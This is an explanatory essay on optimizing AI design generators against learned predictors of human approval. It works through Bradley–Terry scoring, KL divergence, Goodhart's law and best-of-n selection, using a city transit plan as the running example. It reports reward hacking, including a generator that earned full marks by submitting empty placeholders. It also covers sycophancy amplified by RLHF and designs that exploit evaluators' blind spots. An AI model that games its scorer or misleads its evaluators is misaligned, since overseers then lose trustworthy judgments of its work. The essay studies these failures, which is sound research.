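# Optimizing design generators against learned predictors of human approval

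## Design generators, approval predictors and the question about human models

A design generator is an AI system that proposes candidate designs, such as a floor plan, an advertisement, an answer to a question, or a route for a railway. Judging the candidates is harder than proposing them, because no instrument directly measures the quality of most designs that people care about. Developers therefore often train a second model, an approval predictor, on human judgments to predict whether people would approve of a given design. They then use its scores to choose among the generator's proposals or to train the generator further. In work on language models, where this arrangement is most common, engineers call the approval predictor a reward model and call the training method that uses it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

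A high score from an approval predictor is some evidence that a design is good, but a design can also score well because it suits the predictor and the people whose judgments it was trained on, without being good. This matters for one idea in AI safety, which is to build powerful design systems that contain no model of human psychology, in the hope that they will be poor at fooling their users.

### Drexler's design services

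Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early and detailed account of how such systems might work. Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than the single goal-pursuing agent pictured in much of the earlier writing. He used engineering design as a worked example.

In Drexler's scheme, a conversational front end turns the client's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal concept. Another layer translates between that concept and technical specifications, so that client and system can refine the objectives together. The core of the process is a loop he calls generate-and-test, which formulates a candidate design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and repeats. A shared library keeps useful results for later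 projects. Designs that survive screening and comparison with competing designs may go into use, and experience with them informs the next designs. Drexler points out that human engineers already organize their work in much this way, and that no component in the scheme has the task of optimizing the state of the world at large.

Human opinion enters at the scoring step. Some of the constraints are tacit, because no client writes down everything that would make a design unacceptable. Drexler proposed training models to predict human approval and disapproval, and using them to supply "commonsense defaults and constraints". He expected the training data to come from the enormous record of what people do and what others think of it: news, history, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy. He also suggested a crowd-sourced game in which participants try to fool the model with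 difficult cases, whose answers then become training data.

In design work, these models would raise considerations that the client might overlook, include standard useful features by default, and drop options with predictable side effects that people would reject. When a model's prediction is uncertain, the system can ask. Drexler observes that an imperfect model of what people approve of may still be a fairly reliable model of what concerns them, so a good time to consult a person is when a design choice is likely to concern people but their approval is uncertain.

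He also notes that predicting whether people would approve of an outcome is a different task from predicting the outcome, so an approval model can catch a plan with objectionable aims and still pass one with harmful effects that nobody foresaw. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. He warns that systems that provide what people think they want can have bad results, such as news that spreads whether or not it is true, or food that stimulates the appetite whether or not it is healthy.

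Drexler names two causes of that last danger, bad actors and competition for market share. The loop itself may be another cause. If predicted approval is part of the score, generate-and-test searches for whatever raises it, even when the developer is honest and has no rivals. Drexler's remedy for manipulative advice is to optimize the advice for its results on the condition that the client accepts it, but the loop also optimizes for approval.

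### A transit system for a new city

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine developers who want a highly capable AI system they have built to design the mass transit system of a new city. The developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that the AI system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from an invented city, and then on more outlandish invented data, to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. It produces reasonable-looking transit designs, with arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour. Should the developers now run it on the real city's data and build what it proposes?

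Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system modelled people, since they hold that human approval is a less independent check on a system that did. Their example of a transit plan is also useful outside that argument. Such a plan is mostly engineering, and much of its quality is a matter of fact, such as whether the trains run on time. But people judge the plan without seeing the trains run. They have perhaps an afternoon to read a package containing a map of the lines, a timetable, a cost estimate, some pictures of stations and a written case.

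### Learning approval from comparisons

For developers who want an approval predictor for such packages, Drexler's libraries of text would be a broad starting point, and modern language models have in effect absorbed them. The usual next step is to collect comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how an evaluator sees two responses to the same request and marks which is better, often on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers commonly reduce this answer to a simple preference for A or B before training. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good one. However, a preferred answer need not be good, because an evaluator shown two poor transit plans still picks one, and the predictor still learns from that choice.

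The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It gives every design a number and assumes that the gap between two numbers fixes the odds that people prefer one design to the other. If plan A has score a and plan B has score b, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If plan A scores 2 and plan B scores 1, the predicted chance that an evaluator picks A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent. A three-point lead would make it 95 percent, and a tie would make it 50. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent, because the formula uses only the difference. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other designs. If a predictor ranked a hundred bad plans, the scores would not show that all of them are bad.

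Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to choices that evaluators have already made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the evaluator's actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A and 1.31 if the evaluator chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the predictor's parameters to reduce the penalty, which raises the chosen plan's score relative to the other's. The adjustment is larger when the predictor gave the choice a lower probability. The same parameters produce every design's score, so each adjustment also changes the scores of plans that no evaluator has compared. The predictor needs this effect to be useful for new designs, but it also means that the predictor will return a confident score for a plan unlike anything in its training data.

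*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a learned approval predictor as a proxy fitted to comparisons. It recommends judging the predictor by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, its calibration, and the downstream behaviour it leads to. It also warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

In practice the predictor is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project to train general-purpose reasoning models, started from a model with 72 billion parameters and found that a single pass through the human preference data worked best. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a training algorithm, used a model with about one billion parameters and trained only a small scoring layer on 8,000 preference pairs. The resulting predictor agreed with the recorded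 preference in 60 to 61 percent of the pairs it had trained on, where chance would give 50 percent. It was then frozen and used for every optimization run in the study. A predictor this weak shouldn't be taken as typical, but it shows that an optimizer will work to raise a score however poorly that score predicts approval.

### Why developers freeze the predictor

"Frozen" means that the predictor's parameters stay fixed while developers optimize the generator against it. As the generator's proposals change, the predictor isn't updated with human judgments of the new ones until somebody collects fresh comparisons and retrains it.

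Developers optimize against a learned predictor instead of human raters mainly because of cost. Lambert puts the price of one human preference, as of 2026, at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars. Even a smaller data collection contract costs about half a million dollars. Collection is also slow, with a typical contract running for six weeks and delivering data in weekly batches. A developer who draws 100 candidate plans for each of 10,000 practice cities needs a million new scores for every pass, which would cost a million dollars at a dollar each. A frozen predictor supplies them for the price of the computation. It also gives the same plan the same score every time, so developers can compare one run with another.

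A frozen predictor grows out of date because evaluators compared plans from an earlier version of the generator. Lambert notes that practitioners prefer comparisons of outputs from the current model or a closely related one, because different models have different tendencies. Optimization shifts the generator's tendencies toward whatever the predictor rewards.

The standard measure of how far optimization has moved a generator is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The original and optimized generators each assign a probability to every design they might produce. Dividing a design's probability under the optimized generator by its probability under the original gives how many times more likely the design has become. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over designs sampled from the optimized generator. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two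 generators assign identical probabilities.

If the original transit generator proposes rail half the time and buses half the time, and the optimized one proposes rail nine times in ten, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the optimized generator instead always produces a kind of plan that the original produced once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Engineers often call this KL "distance", but it is not strictly a distance, because measuring from the optimized generator to the original gives a different number from measuring the other way. It also doesn't measure whether the designs improved, so a generator that has learned to design much better railways may have the same divergence as one that has learned to draw much prettier maps.

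### True quality, human verdict and predicted verdict

To tell those two generators apart, we have to distinguish three scores that people conflate in everyday talk of a "good" design. The true quality of a transit plan is how good it is by the standard people would endorse if they had full information and all the time they needed. The human verdict is the judgment actual evaluators give with the time and information they have. The predicted verdict is the number the approval predictor returns.

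Kumar and Garrabrant similarly distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures that stand in for it, such as approval, or what looks good on limited information. The human judgments in the training data are stand-ins of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, in a cultural context, and often under time pressure. It gives the example of a labeler who rewards a confident answer that happens to be wrong. Reasonable evaluators also disagree. Some city residents want low fares and others want quiet streets, and a predictor that gives each plan a single score for everybody cannot represent that difference.

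Suppose a plan promises a train every two minutes but leaves no slack in the timetable, so one late departure holds up the whole line. An evaluator with an afternoon to spare finds the written case persuasive and approves the bad plan. Now suppose another plan repeats the phrase "every two minutes" in each paragraph. Evaluators find it tiresome and reject it, but the predictor gets their verdict wrong and scores the plan near the top, because the winning plans in its training comparisons tended to promise frequent trains. The optimization process can't distinguish these two errors, since it receives only a high score in both cases.

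### Where the model of people sits

Kumar and Garrabrant worry most about a generator with an explicit human model, a component built or trained to represent how people think, judge or react. While drafting a plan, a transit generator of this kind could consult a model of the city council, find that councillors seldom check the assumptions behind a ridership forecast, and put the weak part of the plan there. Nobody would have to ask for this, because the human model makes the information available and an objective that rewards approval favors using it.

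At the opposite extreme, developers score the generator without human opinion, using only physical or formal tests such as simulated journey times, the load on a bridge, the cost of a kilometre of tunnel or compliance with a written specification. Such a generator can still exploit a flaw in the simulator, but that flaw has no particular connection with the weaknesses in a city councillor's judgement. The tests are hard to write because, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about. Because a transit system is for people, even stating the task reveals some information about them. A rush-hour simulation, for example, has to assume something about where passengers want to go. Such assumptions reveal less about people than a model of how officials judge proposals would, though the boundary is not sharp.

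Between these extremes lies the arrangement that combines Drexler's loop with the wish to keep human models out of the generator. The developers train the generator on track geometry, soil surveys, vehicle specifications and traffic counts, and leave out everything about how people assess proposals. Its plans then go to a frozen approval predictor, and the scores decide which plans survive or how the generator's parameters change. By Kumar and Garrabrant's own definition the system as a whole does contain a human model, since a learned model of yes-or-no approval is one of their examples. But it sits outside the generator, which never receives anything from it except scores. (A generator built on a language model would be a muddier case, having trained on a great deal of writing by and about people.)

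This separation might be enough to prevent manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant say that manipulation is much easier with a good psychological model, because such a model helps to predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A generator that contains only soil surveys and track geometry has no information about people from which to make those predictions. But every score it receives depends on what evaluators liked in the past, including their mistakes, and optimization may use millions of scores. Can a generator with no model of people, scored by an approval predictor, come to produce designs that exploit the people who evaluate them, and if so, how?

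## Errors of the predictor and errors of the people it predicts

The answer depends on what a high score consists of. For any design, the approval predictor's score is the sum of three parts:

predicted verdict = true quality + evaluator error + predictor error

Evaluator error is the human verdict minus true quality, and predictor error is the predicted verdict minus the human verdict, so by definition they add up to the predicted verdict minus true quality. All three scores must be on the same scale. Since a predictor's scores are meaningful only relative to one another, it is convenient to measure each score from its average over the generator's proposals. This removes any error that is the same for every design, which is harmless anyway. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that exceeds true quality by a constant, which still ranks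 every output correctly. Errors that vary between designs are harmful because they move the designs with larger errors up the ranking.

Suppose that each of the two bad transit plans is one point worse than the average proposal but gets a predicted verdict one point above it. The human verdict on the plan with the fragile timetable is just as high as the predicted one, so the evaluator error is +2 and the predictor error is zero. That plan's promise of frequent trains on a timetable with no slack is an evaluator-exploiting feature, which raises the human verdict without raising true quality. The human verdict on the repetitive plan is correct, so the predictor error is +2 and the evaluator error is zero. The repetition is a predictor-fooling feature, which raises the predicted verdict but would not raise the human verdict.

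Both plans score +1, but the consequences differ once people look at them. Evaluators reject the repetitive plan. The developers lose some computing time and perhaps an afternoon, but gain a comparison that will correct the predictor when they retrain it. The fragile plan wins approval and goes to construction. If the developers add that verdict to their training data, it trains the next predictor to favor fragile plans too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of reward that match the three scores here. It also treats exploiting the proxy alone as less harmful, because people can reject an output they recognize as bad. This protection works only if someone looks at the output. If a system writes thousands of advertisements a day and publishes the best-scoring ones unread, it will also publish designs that fool the predictor.

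Developers can also measure predictor error fairly easily, by showing people a sample of the winning designs and comparing their verdicts with the scores. Evaluator error is harder to measure. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores from a panel of automated judges are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Similarly, if every member of a panel of city councillors overrates the fragile plan by two points, their verdicts are the same as if the plan were two points better. Detecting that error requires simulating a late departure or running the trains.

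### Full marks for an empty answer

An extreme case of a feature that fools the predictor appeared in a system for proposing scientific ideas. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose methods for answering research questions taken from published machine-learning papers. A larger language model judged each idea, given the question and the abstract of the real paper. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method and 0 if it did not.

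During training, the generator began to submit placeholders such as "... your answer here ..." instead of ideas. The judge, which was given the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that it matched the abstract well, and awarded a 1. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. On a chart, this would look like real improvement. Salimi and colleagues discovered the problem by reading samples with full marks, and fixed it by changing the judge.

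They describe the generator as producing the placeholders intentionally, but training can produce them without any intention. Their instructions to the generator contain a template with slots to fill in, so it would not be surprising if an early sample left a slot empty. When nearly every honest attempt earns 0 and an empty slot earns 1, training makes empty slots more common. Wahi makes the general point that an optimizer need not represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping the outputs that score well can be enough to concentrate them on that weakness.

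Unlike an approval predictor, the judge that Salimi and colleagues used was instructed in words rather than trained on human judgments. It still made the kind of error that people catch at once, since no scientist would approve a blank form.

To choose a better judge, the team had seven experts label 177 ideas from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. When a simple version of the judge awarded a 1, the experts agreed 85 percent of the time. In the final version, two copies of the judge model debate and a third decides. This version accepted none of the ideas that the experts rejected, but only 30 percent of those they accepted. On 30 open research questions, experts gave ideas from the generator trained against the final judge 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.83 for the untrained model, and 3.38 against 2.93 for effectiveness, with slightly lower marks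 for feasibility. The trained model had the advantage of picking its most novel idea out of ten. Because the experts' labels are human verdicts, a judge that matched them perfectly would have no predictor error on those ideas but would still accept an idea that had fooled the experts.

Most features that raise a score are less blatant than a blank form, so it takes an experiment to find out whether they fool the predictor, people or both. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon or list formatting, while changing as little else as possible. They made 100 such pairs per feature, asked three people to compare the two answers in each pair, and gave the same pairs to four reward models. For jargon and for vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half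 the time, generally because the models preferred the exaggerated version and people did not. For lists, the models preferred the exaggerated version in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people's choices differed from the models' in only about 15 percent. The models also chose flattering answers about as often as people did.

Jargon and vagueness, then, mostly exploit errors in the predictor rather than in people. Both the predictor and people favor lists, but this alone doesn't make lists evaluator-exploiting, since a list is sometimes easier to use. The preference for jargon may come from the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time, barely more than chance. The models seem to have turned this slight preference into a consistent one.

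### How much of each error a winner carries

A single design can carry both errors, and a simple model can give their rough proportions. Suppose that true quality, evaluator error and predictor error vary independently across the generator's proposals, each normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviations are 1 for quality, 0.5 for evaluator error and 0.8 for predictor error. The developers choose a design whose predicted verdict is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, roughly where the best of a hundred candidates tends to fall.

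The variances of independent quantities add, so the predicted verdict has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.89 and a standard deviation of about 1.37. The chosen design's predicted score is therefore 2.5 × 1.37, or about 3.44 points above average. For independent normal variables, each part's expected contribution to a given total is proportional to its variance. Quality accounts for 1/1.89 of the 3.44 points, which is 1.82. Evaluator error accounts for 0.45 and predictor error for 1.16. When people see the design, they rate it 1.82 + 0.45 = 2.27 points above average, well short of the predicted 3.44.

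With a perfect predictor, the predicted verdict is the human verdict, which has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. The chosen design then scores 2.80 points, of which 2.24 are quality and 0.56 are evaluator error. The table shows the same calculation for two other predictors.

| Standard deviation of predictor error | Expected gain in true quality | Expected evaluator error | Expected predictor error |
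|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.8 | 1.82 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 0.4 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0 |

A better predictor removes the error that people would have caught and passes on their own error more fully. True quality rises by more than the evaluators' error does, so in this example the client is clearly better off with the better predictor. But both grow by the same factor, so error makes up a fifth of what people admire in the winning design in every row, however good the predictor is. With the ordinary predictor, the evaluators' disappointment shows the developers that something is wrong with the scores. The perfect predictor removes that warning, because the evaluators confirm every score even though the design is 0.56 points worse than everybody thinks.

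Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion about flattery without assuming normal distributions. They consider a reward model with unlimited data and capacity, and questions in which the user has signalled a false belief. If annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly must score the agreeing answer higher by the logarithm of those odds, ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. This difference is not an error in the model, because it matches the annotators' preferences.

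The reward model favors agreement or correction depending on the average of these log-odds over pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, which can differ from the majority preference. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is slightly negative, so the reward model favors correction, because the strong preference in one pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

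Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers conclude that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences and not a failure of reward modelling. Their proof supports this conclusion for the ideal reward model. The measurements can't settle whether it holds for real models, because a real model may score agreement higher for reasons its annotators would reject, as with jargon.

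### When polish comes at the expense of substance

The example's reassuring result, that quality rises along with the evaluators' error, depends on the assumptions that the three parts are independent, that quality varies twice as much as evaluator error, and that these proportions hold even for very unusual designs. Independence is doubtful, because a generator that fills its limited pages with attractive station pictures has fewer left for the timetable analysis. If persuasive polish is easier to produce than substance, the designs that evaluators overrate most may tend to be the worse ones.

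Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a general account of this, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. What people want from an output has many dimensions, and an evaluator compresses them into a score. Very different outputs end up with the same score, so the evaluator may be unable to tell a valid proof from a fabricated one. The features that survive compression tend to be easy to measure, such as length, a deferential tone or tidy formatting. Optimization then favors the easiest route to a high score, and producing these features is usually easier than doing better work. Wang and colleagues call this second force "amplification". The third is co-adaptation, in which developers keep updating the evaluator and the generator in response to each other, and the two settle into shared blind spots. While a predictor stays frozen, only compression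 and amplification operate.

Evaluator error arises when people reduce a transit plan to an impression they form in an afternoon. The approval predictor then adds its own error by reducing those impressions to whatever patterns it found in the evaluators' comparisons.

Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimization under such bottlenecks, which seems too strong. Wahi, who builds on the hypothesis, points out that a single number can preserve the whole ordering that a task requires. If only journey time matters, a score based on it loses nothing. The hypothesis is better read as a guide to where errors are likely and a reason to expect a trade-off between error and quality.

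The effect of such a tension is less obvious than it looks. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a score made up of a goal and an error, both normal, that may be related. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative when better designs tend to have less flattering errors. At high scores, each further point of score brings on average

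(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of the goal. For the evaluators in the worked example, a is 1 and b is 0.25. With no covariance, each point of human verdict is worth 0.8 points of quality. With a covariance of −0.25, it is worth a full point. A negative relation makes a high verdict a more reliable sign of quality, because a good plan now has to reach the top in spite of its plain presentation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume for this result that the goal varies more than the error. That assumption can fail when a competent generator's plans are about equally sound but differ greatly in presentation. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, evaluator error has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.8, then their covariance is −0.4. This makes a + c negative, so choosing for high scores lowers quality. With a perfect predictor, a plan chosen for scoring 2.5 standard deviations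 above average is 0.56 points worse than average, but people rate it 1.68 points better. With the ordinary predictor from the first example, the chosen plan is only 0.36 points worse. Improving the predictor harms the client here because the predictor's random mistakes had been weakening the selection for polish.

So improving the predictor does not necessarily improve quality. Under normal distributions, quality falls as the predictor improves if evaluator error varies more than quality and the two have a strong enough negative correlation. Developers can't tell from the human verdicts whether either condition holds, for the reason given in Afrin and Shihab's proof.

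Assuming normal distributions also favors the predictor, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. A flaw of the placeholder kind may appear in few ordinary outputs but cause an enormous error when it does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the independent case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and found only a weak effect with normal errors. But when errors and quality both follow power laws, and large errors are more common than comparably large differences in quality, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

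Majka and El-Mhamdi add an example in which the error has a power-law tail and the largest errors go with the lowest quality. As the score threshold m rises, expected quality falls toward its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the exponent of the power law. If b is 3, raising the threshold tenfold reduces expected quality to a hundredth. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the form they call benign, quality keeps rising even though the score becomes less and less useful for telling which of the top designs is best. The normal case in which quality varies more than error is benign.

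### Goodhart's law without an adversary

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. It matters which of the four require an opponent, because a generator with no aims regarding its evaluators is not one.

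**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect in the worked example with independent errors. Any inexact measure combines quality with noise, so selecting on it partly selects for noise, and the winner is predictably worse than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since one can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting corrects the developers' expectations, but it doesn't lead them to a better plan if it shrinks every score by the same proportion, because the ranking stays the same.

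**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization leads to designs outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Suppose the training comparisons included services with a train every five to fifteen minutes, and people preferred the more frequent ones. A predictor that extends the trend will give a very high score to a plan with a train every twenty seconds, which no signalling system could run safely. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases like this, where the learned relationship was too simple, from cases where the relationship itself changes, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge was built to measure. People can also make judgments outside the range they know. A councillor who learned to trust detailed ridership forecasts when each took months of surveys may still trust them when a generator can write one in seconds.

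**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlated with quality but didn't cause it. Careful engineering teams tend to write long appendices on risk, so in past comparisons the plans with long appendices were often better, but training a generator to write long appendices doesn't make it careful. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton use answer length as their example and expect the effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, and note that the same mistake produces a regressional or extremal effect when one is only selecting among existing options. On that reading, training a generator to produce appendices is a causal case, but picking the plan with the longest appendix from a set of finished plans is not.

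**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent that has its own goals and takes the metric into account when it acts. An example is a contractor who knows how the city scores bids and writes a bid to suit the scoring. A generator trained on soil surveys and track geometry isn't such an agent, because it doesn't know about the councillors and has no goals regarding them.

The regressional, extremal and causal variants can all affect such a generator, and they can favor features that exploit the evaluators as readily as features that fool the predictor. Manheim and Garrabrant class the cobra effect as adversarial, but here it is a borderline case. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training on a predictor's scores resembles the bounty because it changes the generator to suit the metric. Unlike the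 breeders, though, the generator doesn't need to understand what is being rewarded, and only has to change in whatever direction scored well.

Generators built on language models may resemble the breeders more closely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected no adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding shortcuts can teach a language model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task. Such a model could draw on what it has read about people.

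## Choosing the best-scoring of many candidates

The simplest way to optimize against an approval predictor is best-of-n selection, in which developers draw n candidates from the generator, score each one with the predictor and keep the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the generator, so a transit generator that has information only from soil surveys and track geometry gains no more, however often developers repeat the selection. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note that the method is popular for language models because it is simple and performs well, often as well as more elaborate kinds of training.

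Selecting the best-scoring of n candidates changes how likely the client is to receive a given plan. Let u be the fraction of the generator's output whose predicted verdict is no higher than that plan's. The winner scores no higher than the plan only if all n candidates do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating with respect to u gives n × u^(n−1), the factor by which selection multiplies the plan's probability. With 16 candidates, the factor is 16 at the top of the ranking, 3.3 at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 at the median. It equals 1 at about the 83rd percentile, so selection makes every plan below that point rarer.

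### Two limits on selection

Since u is at most 1, the factor is at most n, so selection cannot make any feature more than n times as common, whichever features the predictor scores highly. Counting gives the same limit, because the winner can have a feature only if at least one of the n candidates has it, and the chance of that is at most n times the feature's original rate.

Shapira and colleagues show that picking the best of n candidates changes a feature's rate by exactly n times the covariance between having the feature and u^(n−1), where u is a candidate's rank scaled from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest). Because u^(n−1) is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, a feature spreads only if it is common among the highest-scoring candidates. If a tenth of all plans include a river crossing and are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking, best-of-16 selection doubles their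 share to 20 percent, and generating more candidates doesn't raise it further. If the same plans instead make up the top tenth, their share rises to 81 percent.

The second limit concerns KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the factor over the plans that win. The logarithm of n × u^(n−1) is ln n + (n−1) × ln u. Among winners, the average of ln u is the integral of ln u × n × u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. So

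KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to exact when the generator rarely produces the same design twice. If a generator produces only two plans, each half the time, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for a thousand candidates.

### One plan in ten thousand

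Suppose that one plan in 10,000 has the fragile timetable from the earlier example, along with a ridership forecast that makes it look sensible. The generator produces this combination by accident, since it varies the timetable just as it varies the depth of the tunnels. Evaluators love it, and the predictor has learned their taste well enough to score it above every other plan. It then wins whenever it is among the candidates, which happens with probability

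1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

The table compares this probability with the limit on KL divergence and with the winner's expected score if scores are normally distributed.

| Candidates | KL divergence at most (nats) | Expected top score (standard deviations above average) | Chance that the fragile plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 9.5% |
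| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 63% |

Going from 16 candidates to 10,000 roughly doubles the expected top score but makes selecting the fragile plan about 400 times as likely. The ordinary benefit of drawing more candidates soon grows more slowly, while the chance of selecting a rare exploit rises almost in proportion to the number of candidates until the exploit is selected most of the time. If the developers design systems for 10,000 cities, they can expect one fragile plan without selection, 16 with best-of-16, and about 950 with best-of-1,000.

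Best-of-n selection can deliver designs that exploit people even when the generator has no information about them. Wahi points out that a single round can exploit a scorer without any learning, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base rate and the number of draws. Selection can only return designs that the generator proposed, so the generator must produce the exploit occasionally.

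### Where the knowledge of people comes in

If the developers scored the same candidates with random numbers, the winners would look like the generator's ordinary output. The fragile plan would rank last if they instead used a predictor trained on the verdicts of railway engineers who always check a timetable for slack. The generator and the candidates are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the predictor, which affects the final design by determining which candidate is chosen.

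Picking one of n candidates conveys at most log2 n bits, or 4 bits for 16 candidates, about 10 for a thousand and 13.3 for ten thousand. Suppose a fully persuasive plan needs 40 details to be right, from the order of the chapters to the colour of the map, and the generator gets each one right half the time by chance. A plan with all 40 turns up about once in a trillion draws, so selection will not find it. But if each detail adds equally to the score, the best of a thousand plans has about 30 of them right, compared with 20 in an ordinary plan. Choosing among a thousand plans therefore can't produce an intricate deception, but it can produce a plan that is considerably more persuasive than usual.

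Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turn this into a limit on how much any choice can gain. In their model, each possible response has a value drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original generator is "reward-blind", meaning that what it proposes is independent of those values. If a chooser's selections have KL divergence K from the generator's, then for any positive number t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t makes this

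gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

For 16 candidates, K is at most 1.84 nats and the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect scorer would achieve. The proof applies to any normally distributed quantity that the generator ignores, including evaluator error. If evaluator error has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, best-of-16 selection can raise it by at most 0.96 points on average.

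Aouad and colleagues prove a second limit, which depends on the amount of training data the predictor has. If the data contain M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible responses suits a given task, the gain is at most σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With 1,000 comparisons and p at 1 percent, that is 2.47 standard deviations. The first limit reaches this level at about 55 candidates. Adding more candidates can't raise the gain above it, because the data contain no further information about which is best. The model assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that weren't compared. A real predictor generalizes, so the number is only an illustration.

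### When more candidates make the design worse

Generating more candidates often helps the client, even though the winner's score then contains more error. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the best of 16 plans is 1.29 points better than average in true quality, with 0.32 points of evaluator error. The best of 1,000 is 2.36 points better, with 0.59 points of error. A large error is not always harmful. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so neither Wahi's constant error nor doubling every score would change the winner.

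Choosing the best-scoring candidate does harm only if true quality falls toward the top of the ranking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treat average true quality as a function of u, a candidate's percentile in the ranking. In their example, it is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), which peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. On a scale where the peak is 1, a single random draw has an expected quality of 0.19. With selection, expected quality rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000, while the predicted verdict keeps rising.

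Khalaf and colleagues identify four ways quality can change as the number of candidates, n, increases: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. The pattern depends on whether average quality rises or falls with predicted score at the bottom of the ranking and at the top. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, adding candidates helps at first and then harms. However, the turning point may be below n = 1, in which case every extra candidate lowers quality.

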